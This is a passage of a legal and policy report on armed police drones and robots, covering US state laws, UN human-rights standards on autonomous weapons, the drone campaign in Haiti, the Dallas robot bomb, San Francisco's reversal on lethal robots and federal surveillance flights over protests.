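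The section takes its definition of a dangerous weapon from the federal law against bringing weapons into government buildings. The definition covers any device or substance used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury, except a pocketknife with a blade shorter than two and a half inches. The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) gave guns, bombs, fireworks and flamethrowers as examples of things not to attach to a drone.

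A gun on a police drone clearly meets that definition. Pepper spray probably does not, and a Taser is debatable, given deaths like those Cook cited in North Dakota. Section 363 therefore leaves police some of the freedom to arm drones with less-lethal weapons that North Dakota's law did.

It is not entirely clear whether the section applies to police. It has no exemption for them, and federal aviation law elsewhere defines a "person" to include government authorities, so the natural reading is that a police department needs the FAA's permission to fly a drone with a gun. But a department could argue otherwise, because the section never mentions police and the FAA addressed its 2019 warning to "the general public".

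The FAA's power to make exceptions matters more, because Congress did not say when the agency should grant one. The FAA could approve an armed police drone without requiring an emergency or a human decision before each shot, although its expertise is in aviation safety, not in judging when police may shoot. Its approval would lift only the federal prohibition, so state bans such as Virginia's would still apply.

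### A flying camera with a pilot

Legislators in these years thought of a drone as a camera that somebody flew. Even Becker, who worried most about distance, described a person making the decision from too far away. North Dakota's statute refers to the equipment that "the pilot in command" needs to operate the aircraft. Virginia defines a drone as an aircraft on which no human can intervene "from within or on the aircraft", which means only that nobody is aboard. That definition covers both a drone under a deputy's control and one that finds its own target.

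A complete ban on armed police drones applies whether a person or a program would fire the weapon. The distinction matters in states where legislators left some weapons lawful. North Dakota's law allows police drones to carry pepper spray. It does not require a person to decide when to release the spray, or limit how many such drones one officer may operate.

All these laws also cover only aircraft, so none of them applies to a robot on wheels. Legislators knew that such machines existed. Oregon's 2016 bill on armed drones also amended the state's hunting law, which requires wildlife officials to ban the use of drones to hunt or harass animals. For that ban only, Oregon defined a drone to include any vehicle that can operate on land, "either remotely or autonomously", without a human occupant.

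## Human-rights standards for machines used by police, 2013 to 2026

In the spring of 2013, as Virginia banned weapons on police drones, Christof Heyns asked all countries to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots, which pick their own targets, until they had agreed on rules. American legislators had not considered such machines. Heyns, a South African law professor, was the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert who reports on unlawful killings by governments. His report was mostly about war, but he also warned that rulers could use the robots to suppress demonstrations and terrorize their own people. He repeated an observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups.

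### Why police force has stricter rules than war

A government must protect everyone under its authority, including suspects, and under human-rights law a police officer may use force against a person only because of what that person is doing or about to do. In war, a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep or walking away, because he belongs to the enemy's forces. Heyns contrasted the people a state must protect with its wartime enemies in a 2014 report to the UN General Assembly, as the legal news service JURIST reported. The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary*, a study of autonomous weapons, calls the limit on police a duty to "individuate" force and contrasts it with the killing of whole categories of people in war.

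The standard reference for police is the *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms*, which a United Nations crime congress adopted in Havana in 1990. Officers must try nonviolent means first if they can. They may shoot at a person only to stop a grave danger, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only if less extreme means would fail. They may kill intentionally only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". They must identify themselves and give a warning, unless that would be dangerous or pointless. These rules are stricter than the American constitutional test of reasonableness.

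An officer who follows the rules on the use of force has to keep checking facts that can change in seconds. A man with a knife may drop it, or he may not have understood the warning. There may be time to wait for a negotiator. Nobody can know these things in advance, so the rules call for judgment on the spot.

The Basic Principles also forbid governments to punish officers for refusing an order to use force that would breach the Principles. They therefore treat refusal as a safeguard, which is lost when a machine fires by itself because no officer can refuse.

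The United Nations General Assembly welcomed the Basic Principles in 1990, but they do not legally bind governments. The law on policing can also be less strict than the law of war. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows it for policing, so using a drone to release tear gas may be legal at a protest even though it would be illegal in battle.

### Heyns's case against autonomous police weapons

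In 2014 Heyns told the Human Rights Council, in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, that many countries needed to bring their laws on police force up to international standards. In October he asked the General Assembly whether remote-controlled weapons "should be as readily viewed as legal weapons" in policing as in war, and who would be responsible if something went wrong, according to Common Dreams (2014). He also feared that officers would trust the label "less lethal" and stop checking whether they were using too much force.

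Heyns (2016) concluded in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems* that fully autonomous weapons "should have no role to play in law enforcement". He argued that police have a duty to protect the public and that the law requires them to judge whether force against a particular person is a last resort. With a fully autonomous weapon, the last human decision may come when an officer switches it on, before anyone knows whom it will meet or what that person will be doing. In that case, nobody makes the judgment that the law requires.

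Heyns also objected on grounds of dignity. A person facing an autonomous weapon has nobody to plead with, and he thought it degrading for a machine to decide whether someone lives. This objection would apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes than officers do. It will not persuade people who care only about the number of wrongful deaths, but his argument about judgment does not depend on the dignity objection.

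Heyns accepted some uses of remote control. He thought machines could extend what people can do, provided that people kept "meaningful human control", and he thought greater control brought greater responsibility. On that view, the deputies in Sacramento would have had less excuse for a mistaken shooting than officers rushing into the dark garage, because the drone gave them a close view and time to think. Heyns (2017) also suggested dropping "lethal" from the name for autonomous weapons, since police might arm such machines with less-lethal weapons.

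The best reply to Heyns is that a machine has no life to protect. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot can therefore hold its fire when it is unsure of its target. Uotinen's thesis on war, *In the Absence of Mercy*, describes a related argument that machines are free of the stress and panic that can increase casualties. The point applies even better to police, who often justify a shooting by their fear of being killed. A robot can let a man with a knife come close and risk only damage to itself. An operator at a safe distance could hardly plead self-defense under either the Basic Principles or the American test.

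This is a good reason to send a machine into the garage, but not to let it choose when to shoot. A deputy operating a robot from the driveway is as safe as one who leaves the decision to software. A lack of fear does not help software tell a knife from a phone, and a police department could still program its robots to shoot early.

### From advice to treaty law

The UN Human Rights Committee has more authority than Heyns, who could only make recommendations. It monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds the countries that have joined it, including the United States, Israel, India and Haiti. The Committee explains the treaty in "general comments", which are the most authoritative reading of its obligations, though the comments themselves are not binding.

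In General Comment 36 on the right to life, adopted in 2018, the Committee said that countries should not develop or operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment, in war or peace, unless it has been established that their use respects that right. The Committee did not specify who must check that a country has met this condition. The comment's ordinary rules on police force, which allow potentially lethal force only against an imminent threat, apply to remote-controlled weapons just as they do to pistols.

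The Committee went further in its 2020 General Comment 37, on peaceful assembly, saying that fully autonomous weapons that can use lethal force on a crowd without meaningful human intervention "must never be used for law enforcement during assemblies". This is the clearest UN statement on the subject, but it covers only lethal force. A drone that released tear gas autonomously would fall under the Committee's general rules for crowds, which allow tear gas only as a last resort, after a warning and time to leave.

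Also in 2020, the UN human rights office published guidance on less-lethal weapons. It lists six principles for any use of force by police: legality, necessity, proportionality, non-discrimination, precaution and accountability. Precaution matters most for machines because it covers the planning of an operation as well as the use of force. A police chief who sends only an armed drone to make an arrest, with nobody nearby to accept a surrender, may have violated this principle before the drone arrives.

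Human Rights Watch also relied on human-rights law in its 2025 report on autonomous weapons, pointing out that this law applies in both peace and war. The report's definition of these weapons does not cover an armed drone that an officer steers and fires.

| Source | Does it bind governments? | Autonomous weapons | Remote-controlled weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Principles (1990) | No | General rules on force | General rules on force |
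| Heyns (2013 to 2016) | No | No role in policing | Doubtful, but possible with human control |
| General Comment 36 (2018) | No, but it interprets a binding treaty | Only if their use respects the right to life | General rules on force |
| General Comment 37 (2020) | No, but it interprets a binding treaty | No lethal ones at assemblies | General rules on crowds |
| UN guidance on less-lethal weapons (2020) | No | Six general principles | Six general principles |
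| Human Rights Watch (2025) | No | A threat to human rights | Outside its definition |

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That convention restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs in armed conflict. Its amended first article excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots", the situations in which police would be most likely to use armed machines against a crowd.

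The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. Midway through, 98 countries supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Supporters gave up one phrase after another during the last night, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" or a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". On the morning of November 21, the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Drafting will continue until 2028, and an expert group will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

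Even a success in Geneva might have done little for protesters. Countries may give a new protocol a wider scope than the convention, but the draft that delegates discussed on the final Friday was about applying international humanitarian law, which is the law of war. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) turned from the Geneva talks to American police and wrote that many residents and lawmakers were realizing that no laws protected them. Some states, however, including Virginia and Maine, ban armed police drones.

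Other UN bodies could fill the gap but have so far done little. In December 2023 the General Assembly affirmed that human-rights law applies to autonomous weapons, which implies that police must obey that law when they use such weapons. The resolution set no specific rules for police. The Human Rights Council commissioned a study of new technologies in 2022, but limited it to "the military domain". Heyns had warned that no other UN body was likely to deal with these weapons in policing if the Council did not.

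### Tear-gas drones in Israel and India

Police and soldiers have used remote-controlled drones on crowds. In the spring of 2018, Israeli forces began dropping tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza border fence. Israel regarded the protests as part of its armed conflict with Hamas, which shows that a government can dispute which law applies. In April 2022, Israeli police also used a tear-gas drone at the al-Aqsa mosque compound in Jerusalem.

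In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on farmers marching toward Delhi to demand guaranteed crop prices. Some farmers flew kites to bring the drones down. Officials in neighboring Punjab complained that Haryana's drones had crossed the state border.

A person controlled these drones, but tear gas spreads, so an operator cannot confine it to people throwing stones. The drone also lets police gas the middle or back of a crowd, beyond the range of officers at the front. That could help police reach a violent group, or it could drive people toward the police line they were trying to leave. Even if an operator approved each canister, whether police obeyed the Committee's rules depends on what warning they gave and whether people had somewhere to go.

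### Haiti's explosive drones

The deadliest test has come in Haiti, where criminal gangs control large areas. Since March 1, 2025, a government task force has attacked them with small drones carrying explosives. Almost 200 foreign contractors work in the task force alongside some Haitian police, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026). The contractors work for Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince, a former US Navy SEAL. The pilot sees the drone's view through goggles until the drone explodes. Spagnolo (2017), in *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement*, had called the subject "sci-fi reflections on a lo-fi reality", and the drones used in Haiti are indeed simple and steered by people.

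Using reports from organizations operating in Haiti, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted at least 1,243 people killed and 738 injured in 141 drone operations up to January 21, 2026. The dead included 43 adult civilians and 17 children, according to Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes including 60 civilians* (2026). AP reported that one operation killed 57 people. Each operation killed almost nine people on average, whereas a similar drone in Ukraine usually kills one. Il Post points out that Haiti's drones explode in crowded neighborhoods, and some operations may also have used more than one drone.

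The UN mission in Haiti, BINUH, publishes quarterly counts of residents without gang ties whom the drones killed or injured. The latest figures come from its *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) and *Haiti* (2026), and from Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026), which carries a UN news report.

| Period | Residents killed or injured by explosive drones |
|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 32, including two girls |
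| January to March 2026 | 69 (41 killed, 28 injured), including five children |
| April to June 2026 | 9, including six children |
| July to September 2026 | 14 (4 killed, 10 injured), with two children among the dead |

Gangs have left some central neighborhoods that were frequent targets, and Il Post reports that strikes have slowed as a result. The decline therefore does not necessarily mean that the pilots became more careful.

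Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said that most of the drone strikes in Haiti were "likely unlawful under international human rights law", according to NY Carib News. *Over 1200 killed in drone strikes in Haiti* (Peoples Dispatch, 2026) reported that Human Rights Watch examined videos of strikes and found that the people hit did not appear to pose an imminent threat to life. The Haitian government could argue that the fighting has become an armed conflict, in which it may attack gang fighters because of their status as fighters. BINUH treats the strikes as law enforcement, in which gang membership alone does not justify killing someone.

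The drones may also have saved lives. A clergyman in Haiti told Il Post that the drones had helped police capture a strategic checkpoint near Kenscoff, a rural area where gangs killed 164 civilians in July and August 2026. But to meet the human-rights standard, the government would have to show that each killing was necessary, even if the campaign was useful.

Nobody has published a count of the strikes that human pilots called off, so it is hard to tell what they prevented. BINUH's figures for the first quarter of 2026 offer some indirect evidence. Security operations killed 1,149 people, 626 of them in ground operations, which leaves 523 killed by drones. Residents without gang ties made up about 8 percent of the drone deaths and 25 percent of the deaths on the ground. Pilots with a live view may therefore have spared bystanders whom officers in a gunfight would have hit. The comparison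 is rough because it depends on who counts as a gang member in a neighborhood that a gang controls, and because drones and ground forces may have attacked different places.

The pilots could do little for the suspects. A pilot whose only tool is an explosive can only attack or turn away, whereas an officer can shout a warning, wait, wound or arrest. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* (2026) describes a drone strike on September 20, 2025, that killed children near a place where a gang was handing out gifts. The strike happened even though the pilot had a live picture.

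Human control has not produced much accountability either. The public does not know which person made the decision in each strike. In *Haiti*, a statement on the strikes, Amnesty International called on the authorities to clarify who was operating the drones and under what law. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, BINUH said it had received no information that the authorities had opened any investigation into deaths caused by the security forces or the company.

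The campaign also needed few people. Fewer than 200 contractors and some police officers carried out attacks that killed more than a thousand people, and most of Haiti's police did not have to take part. But a larger force on the ground might not have shown more restraint. In the first three months of 2026, BINUH recorded at least 40 victims of executions or attempted executions, allegedly by police officers who were close enough to see whom they were shooting.

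## From the Dallas robot bomb to San Francisco's reversal, 2016 to 2022

In July 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, killed a man with an explosive carried by a remote-controlled robot. On the night of July 7, Micah Johnson had opened fire on officers at a protest march downtown, killing five of them and injuring nine other people, before taking cover in a college building. Negotiators talked to him for hours, and he told them he wanted to kill more officers. Early on July 8, police put about a pound of plastic explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to his hiding place and set off the charge. Dallas police were the first to kill a suspect with a robot, according to *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022).

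The police chief, David Brown, approved the plan and later said the other options would have put officers in grave danger. Officers steered the robot and detonated the charge, so a human was in the loop throughout.

The Dallas police did not need a new law to kill Johnson with a bomb carried by a robot. State drone laws covered only aircraft, so the ordinary law on police use of force applied. Johnson had just killed five people and was threatening to kill more, so he posed the kind of danger *Tennessee v. Garner* requires before police may use deadly force. In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers involved.

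The killing is harder to justify under the stricter standard of the United Nations' Basic Principles. Johnson was cornered, and police might have waited longer or sent the robot in with tear gas. But he still had a rifle, and waiting meant keeping officers near it. The grand jury did not have to settle this question, because its job was to decide whether anyone should face criminal charges, and it could not set rules for future standoffs.

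### California requires a public vote

Five years later, on September 30, 2021, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), which gave California cities a reason to write such rules in advance. It requires police departments to get approval from their governing body, such as a city council, for equipment that the law treats as military. Approval must be by ordinance, so elected officials have to vote in public.

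The list of equipment includes armored vehicles, explosive breaching tools, tear gas, beanbag rounds, and remotely piloted air and ground machines, whether or not they carry weapons. According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022), a department must write a policy that explains each item's purpose, the rules for using it, its cost, the training officers need and who will enforce the policy. The elected body may approve the policy only if it finds, among other things, that no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety for officers and civilians. Every year the department must publish a report on how it used the equipment and hold a public meeting, after which the elected body decides whether to renew its approval.

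One clause requires police to get fresh approval before using equipment they already own "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved". A California department with a bomb-disposal robot therefore cannot lawfully use it to deliver a bomb, as Dallas police did, unless its policy allows that use.

But a vague policy may still allow robots to use force. Jennifer Tu was tracking the new policies for the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization. As she understood it, most departments had not mentioned robots at all. She told Mission Local (2022), a San Francisco news site, that most policies had probably "left room for robots to use force".

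AB 481 requires elected officials to take responsibility for the rules on police robots, but it does not forbid police to kill with a robot or require a human decision before they do. The governor later vetoed a statewide ban on armed police robots, so California still has none.

Oakland considered letting police kill with robots before San Francisco did. Its police discussed with a civilian oversight council a device called a PAN disruptor, which fits on a robot and uses a blank shotgun shell to blast a bomb with water. The police acknowledged that in an emergency they could load it with live rounds. In October 2022, after public opposition, they dropped the language that would have allowed lethal use, but said they hoped to return to it. They settled for pepper spray, according to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), an Associated Press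 report. North Dakota's legislators had made much the same compromise in 2015.

### How San Francisco came to approve lethal robots

San Francisco's police had 17 robots, of which 12 worked. Officers controlled all of them remotely and used them mainly to inspect suspected bombs or look into places too dangerous to enter. The police said they had never used a robot to attack anybody. One of the robots was a Remotec F5A, which Mission Local identified as the model the Dallas police had used.

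The department's first draft of its AB 481 policy did not mention force by robots. Aaron Peskin, chair of the Rules Committee of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, added a sentence: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." A week later the police crossed it out in red and replaced it with a sentence allowing robots as a "deadly force option" when the risk of death to the public or officers was imminent and would "outweigh any other force option available to SFPD".

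The replacement was badly drafted because it compared a danger with a weapon. It presumably meant that a robot had to be a better choice than anything else the police had. Peskin accepted it because the department had persuaded him that lethal force might sometimes be the only option, and his committee approved the policy unanimously.

The full board took up the policy on November 29, 2022. Supervisor Hillary Ronen, an opponent of lethal robots, proposed changes that failed by one vote. Peskin then offered two amendments, which appear in full in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022). The first replaced the clumsy comparison with a last-resort test. Officers would have to try other kinds of force or de-escalation, or consider them and conclude that they would not work. The second allowed only the chief of police, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief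 of special operations to authorize a robot to use deadly force. (NBC Palm Springs (2022), carrying a CNN report, mentioned two such officials, but the minutes list three.) The board approved the amended policy 8 to 3.

The last-resort test was looser than it sounded, because officers could satisfy it by considering alternatives without trying any. That may be unavoidable when somebody is shooting. The command approval rule was stricter than an ordinary human-in-the-loop requirement, which any trained operator could satisfy. But a senior officer at headquarters might know less than the officers at the scene, and the amendment did not specify what that senior officer had to see or ask before approving.

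News reports presented the vote as a new power to kill. It was also the city's first limit on that power, since San Francisco had never approved or prohibited force by robots. Without a rule, a chief could have improvised as Brown did in Dallas. However, the vote officially approved something the police had never done, and AB 481 would have made it difficult for them to claim approval under a policy that did not mention force by robots.

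### The case for an explosive and the case against

The San Francisco police wanted the option of using robots against a mass killer whom officers could not reach safely. *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) said that the department owned no robots with lethal weapons and did not plan to fit any with guns. In extreme circumstances, though, a robot could carry an explosive charge to break into a structure where a violent or armed person was hiding. The charge would "incapacitate or disorient" that person and might kill them. Chief William Scott called this a last resort at a time when "unthinkable mass violence is becoming more commonplace".

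Dallas shows that such an emergency can happen. It is weaker evidence that an explosive is the right response to most mass killings, which tend to happen around other people, because a bomb might kill hostages or wounded victims along with the gunman. A bomb is safest to use against someone who is alone, as Johnson was, but that is often when police can most safely wait. The case for the robot is therefore strongest in a narrow situation, where an isolated gunman can still shoot people and officers cannot stop him without being shot themselves. A spokesman for the department said it had no specific plan for using lethal force with a robot because the need would be so rare.

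Ronen's main objection was that a robot "creates this false distance that makes killing the individual easier", as quoted in Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022). Becker had said much the same about drones in North Dakota. The ACLU added that an operator who sees the scene through a robot's cameras is more likely to use force wrongly or on the wrong person. The Dallas killing is not good evidence for either objection, because the police talked to Johnson for hours before they used the robot and knew who he was and what he had done. But the objections concern what would happen if police routinely used robots this way, which one unusual case cannot show.

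Other opponents were concerned about who would be killed. Shamann Walton, the board's president, said that police already used force disproportionately against Black people and other people of color, and that the city should look for alternatives to force. Tifanei Moyer, a civil rights lawyer, said the debate was about whether police could use robots to "execute citizens without a trial". That phrase fits a planned killing better than a response to an immediate threat, and the same complaint applies to any police shooting.

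Observers also disagreed about how likely the tactic was to spread. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that police departments do not necessarily buy the deadlier products that robotics companies offer. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and several other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots.

### The reversal

On Monday, December 5, Ronen, Walton and Supervisor Dean Preston joined a protest outside City Hall. More than 100 people came, according to a press release titled *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*. Some carried signs reading "We all saw that movie… No Killer Robots." The press release mentioned doubts about whether the first vote had met the state's transparency requirements, and Preston argued that the public had had too little time to comment.

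The ordinance needed a second vote to become law. The second vote is usually a formality, but when the board met on December 6, Peskin moved to reopen the text.

Peskin's first motion deleted the restrictions that the board had added a week earlier but did not add a ban, so, read literally, it would have left the looser police wording in the policy. It passed 6 to 5, with Ronen and Walton among those voting no. The board then unanimously canceled that vote, and Peskin moved the same deletion with a new sentence: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option."

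The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022) for December 6 show that the board added the ban by 8 votes to 3, then passed the whole equipment ordinance, including the ban, by 11 to 0. The three supervisors who had opposed the ban evidently preferred an equipment policy with it to no policy at all. News reports differ because they cite different votes. Fortune reported that the board voted unanimously for the ban, while Valrey, in *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now*, quotes EFF's Matthew Guariglia describing an 8-to-3 vote.

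| Date (2022) | What the board voted on | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 29 | Ronen's changes | 5 | 6 |
| November 29 | Last-resort test | 9 | 2 |
| November 29 | Approval by one of three senior officers | 11 | 0 |
| November 29 | Policy allowing deadly force by robots | 8 | 3 |
| December 6 | Deleting the restrictions without adding a ban (canceled) | 6 | 5 |
| December 6 | Ban on deadly force by robots | 8 | 3 |
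| December 6 | Equipment ordinance with the ban | 11 | 0 |
| December 13 | Final passage | 10 | 1 |

Supervisors Peskin, Connie Chan, Gordon Mar, Myrna Melgar and Ahsha Safai had changed sides within a week. Mar said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). Matt Dorsey, Rafael Mandelman and Catherine Stefani voted against the ban. Some officials who still wanted to allow lethal robots argued that nothing substantive had changed since November. The facts of policing had not changed, but the supervisors had learned how strongly many of their constituents objected.

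Dorsey cast the only vote against the ordinance on December 13, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022). The mayor signed it on December 22, and it took effect on January 22, 2023, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2023).

### What the ban covers

The ban covers only deadly force, whereas the sentence Peskin first proposed would have prohibited any force by a robot against a person. A robot with pepper spray would not violate the ban, although the department would need the board's approval for that new use.

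Explosives are a harder case. In its November statement, the police department classified a robot's breaching charge as an "intermediate" use of force that becomes deadly force if it kills or seriously injures someone. Officers could therefore argue that a charge meant to open a wall and stun the man behind it is not a "deadly force option", even though it might kill him. The argument is weak, since the department also called the robots a "potentially deadly force option" in the same statement and the supervisors were clearly trying to stop this use. But Peskin's original sentence would have ruled out the argument.

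The ban is in the policy's section on remotely piloted ground vehicles, which lists the department's 17 robots. It does not apply to the city's sheriff, who needs a separate policy. An emergency exception in the policy also lets outside police agencies bring unlisted equipment into the city, so another agency's robot might be subject to different rules.

A violation is not a crime under the policy. The department would investigate the officer, and the chief could impose a suspension of up to ten days or ask the Police Commission, a civilian body that oversees the department, for a heavier penalty. The ordinance also says the city accepts no liability for damages if it fails to carry the ordinance out. The family of someone killed by a robot would have to sue under other law, such as the Fourth Amendment.

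On December 6, the supervisors also made a copy of the ordinance, cut it down to the section on ground robots and sent it to the Rules Committee. Peskin wanted the police to keep using robots for bombs and reconnaissance during what he called a "very controversial discussion" about force. The board could use the copy to allow lethal robots later. It is unclear what the committee did with it, but the ban was still in the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* as posted in May 2026.

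### The department's drones, 2024 to 2026

The 2022 policy did not cover aerial drones, so its ban on lethal ground robots did not automatically extend to them. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 233-24* (2024) states that the earlier equipment policy "does not contain any provisions" for drones. In March 2024 the city's voters approved Proposition E, which allowed police to use drones in vehicle pursuits and active criminal investigations. The board approved a drone policy that September by 9 votes to 2.

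By then, the police had already bought drones. *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones*, from AFSC, the Quaker group that employed Tu, accused them of acquiring six that May without the approval that AB 481 requires. If the accusation is correct, it shows the law's main weakness, which is that it depends on the police asking for permission before they act. The supervisors approved a drone policy anyway.

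Drone use then grew quickly. In a letter quoted in 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (2026), the city's Public Defender and other groups wrote that the department had reported about 1,122 drone deployments in 2025, including patrols, and that the board's policy allowed roughly 350. By May 2026 the police were making more than 600 flights a month, Melendez and Myers reported in *A look at SFPD's new drone program* (2026). These were camera flights, and none of the complaints about them involved a weapon.

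In 2026 the department proposed a new general order, a standing rule for its officers, that would let drones go almost anywhere an officer could. But the June draft of the order, the San Francisco Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), forbids officers to use drones "as a force option". Because the clause does not specify "deadly" force, it covers less-lethal weapons too. This is closer to what Peskin first wanted for robots than to what the board passed. The draft also defines drones as aircraft "controlled remotely or autonomously", so the prohibition applies even when software flies the drone.

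The draft also lets a drone operator decline all or part of a mission because of policy, safety concerns or federal aviation rules. It does not mention conscience, though an operator could cite the ban on force when refusing to use a drone as a weapon.

Critics, including the Public Defender, focused on surveillance, objecting that police could watch people who were not suspected of anything and then look for a reason to investigate them. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, argued that the department's drone use had outpaced its written policy and evaded oversight. The Police Commission delayed the order in September and approved it on October 14. The vote was 5 to 1, and the order still needed the Board of Supervisors' approval, according to Solinsky Duryea (2026), in *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest*. A month later, Bultman (2026),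 in *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns*, reported vague and missing entries in the flight records. Poor records also matter for weapons, because supervisors need to know what happened on a flight to enforce limits on it.

### A dispute about remote control

The argument in San Francisco was about killing by remote control. The police had no robots that could hunt people by themselves and did not ask for any, although some of the protesters' language suggested such machines. An officer would have driven the robot and detonated the charge, with permission from one of three senior officials. A law that required only a human in the loop would have permitted both the Dallas killing and the policy of November 29. The opponents wanted a stricter rule that would prohibit killing by robot even with human approval.

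Opponents of lethal robots won the ban by persuading five supervisors, and supporters could undo it the same way. Six of the eleven supervisors can pass an ordinance to lift the ban, unless the mayor vetoes it, and supporters can try at each annual review under AB 481. Guariglia thought the ban offered some protection because anyone who wanted lethal robots would now have to persuade the board to abandon it. Voting in public also helps, but only if people notice in time. In November 2022, the lethal policy had already passed committee unanimously before the large protests began.

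The police drone provisions that the city's voters passed in Proposition E are harder to change than the supervisors' robot ban. Until January 1, 2027, the board needs eight votes to amend or repeal the drone provisions.

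## Troops and military drones over American protests, 2020 to 2026

City legislators, such as San Francisco's supervisors, can decide what their own police fly but not what federal agencies fly. On May 29, 2020, four days after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, people watching public flight-tracking sites noticed a Predator drone circling over Minneapolis during the protests. It belonged to U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which had sent it from North Dakota.

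CBP's drone carried cameras and no weapons, though the Air Force arms the same model, the MQ-9, with missiles. The agency said federal law enforcement officers in Minneapolis had asked for live video but turned out not to need it, so the drone left. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP, flew over protests in more than a dozen cities that year, according to DefenseScoop's *California lawmaker looks to curb agencies from using military drones*.

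### The National Guard's camera planes

The Air National Guard also conducted surveillance, using RC-26B planes on seven flights over Minneapolis, Phoenix, Washington and El Dorado County in California from June 1 to 4, 2020. The RC-26B is a small twin-engine airliner that the Guard had fitted with cameras, mainly for counter-drug work. Two pilots fly it while a third crew member operates the cameras.

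Thirty-five members of Congress complained, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper ordered an investigation. The Air Force Inspector General's *RC-26B Operations 1* (2020) found that the cameras recorded ordinary and infrared images that showed buildings, roads and the basic features of vehicles, but not a person's face, race or gender. It also found that the planes had no equipment for collecting phone or radio signals, and that crews did not track individuals, although the investigators saw a risk that they could have. An Associated Press report carried by PBS said the crews gathered information on fires and on the size and movement of crowds.

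The investigators were more critical of how the flights came about. Pentagon policy required the Defense Secretary's approval before anyone used intelligence equipment for other purposes. The National Guard Bureau, the Pentagon office that coordinates the state Guards, defined such equipment by the budget that paid for it, and wrongly concluded that the RC-26B was not an intelligence aircraft. The investigators partly blamed vague Pentagon policies for the mistake. They also found that the Bureau had put crews in the wrong legal status. On paper, all but one member of the West Virginia crew that flew over Washington were on counter-drug duty. Law & Crime's *Air Force OIG* pointed out that the findings contradicted Attorney General William Barr's legal justification for the flights.

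The governors of Minnesota, Arizona and California had called on the Guard for help during the unrest, and the Arizona and California flights each carried two local law enforcement officers. In Washington, however, Esper's spoken order activating the Guard did not mention aerial observation, and neither the Secretary of the Army nor the D.C. Guard's senior officers requested the flights. The investigators concluded that the Bureau had "leaned forward" to offer them, and found no evidence that the President, Esper or the Army Secretary knew about them before the news media did.

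The inspector general found that the flights had not broken the rules against military spying on Americans, but that the Bureau had failed to get proper permission. The Associated Press emphasized the first finding, and Air Force Times (2020) emphasized the second. None of the inspector general's six recommendations called for punishing anyone.

The Washington flights show that small operations can escape oversight. The Defense Secretary would notice if a President sent thousands of soldiers into a city, but a few crew members and a cooperative office put a military aircraft over the capital without the knowledge of the officials who were supposed to approve it.

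### A border agency's drones over Los Angeles

In June 2025, immigration raids set off protests in Los Angeles, and CBP flew Predator drones over the city. The agency said the drones were supporting other federal officers, including those of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and watching for threats to them. It denied surveilling activities protected by the First Amendment. The agency can rely on a statute that directs its air branch to fly joint operations with ICE and, where appropriate, with other police agencies. The Department of Homeland Security also posted drone video of the unrest on social media and called the people in it rioters, which had little to do with keeping officers safe.

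The Posse Comitatus Act and the Pentagon's rules on domestic drones do not bind CBP, a civilian police agency whose ordinary work is enforcing the law. Those limits depend on who operates an aircraft rather than on its design. In 2020, military rules therefore covered a converted airliner flown by the Guard but not a drone designed for war that CBP flew. The Fourth Amendment does apply to CBP, but the Supreme Court held in the 1980s that police who look down from public airspace with the naked eye are not conducting a search. The amendment therefore does little to restrict flights over a protest in the street.

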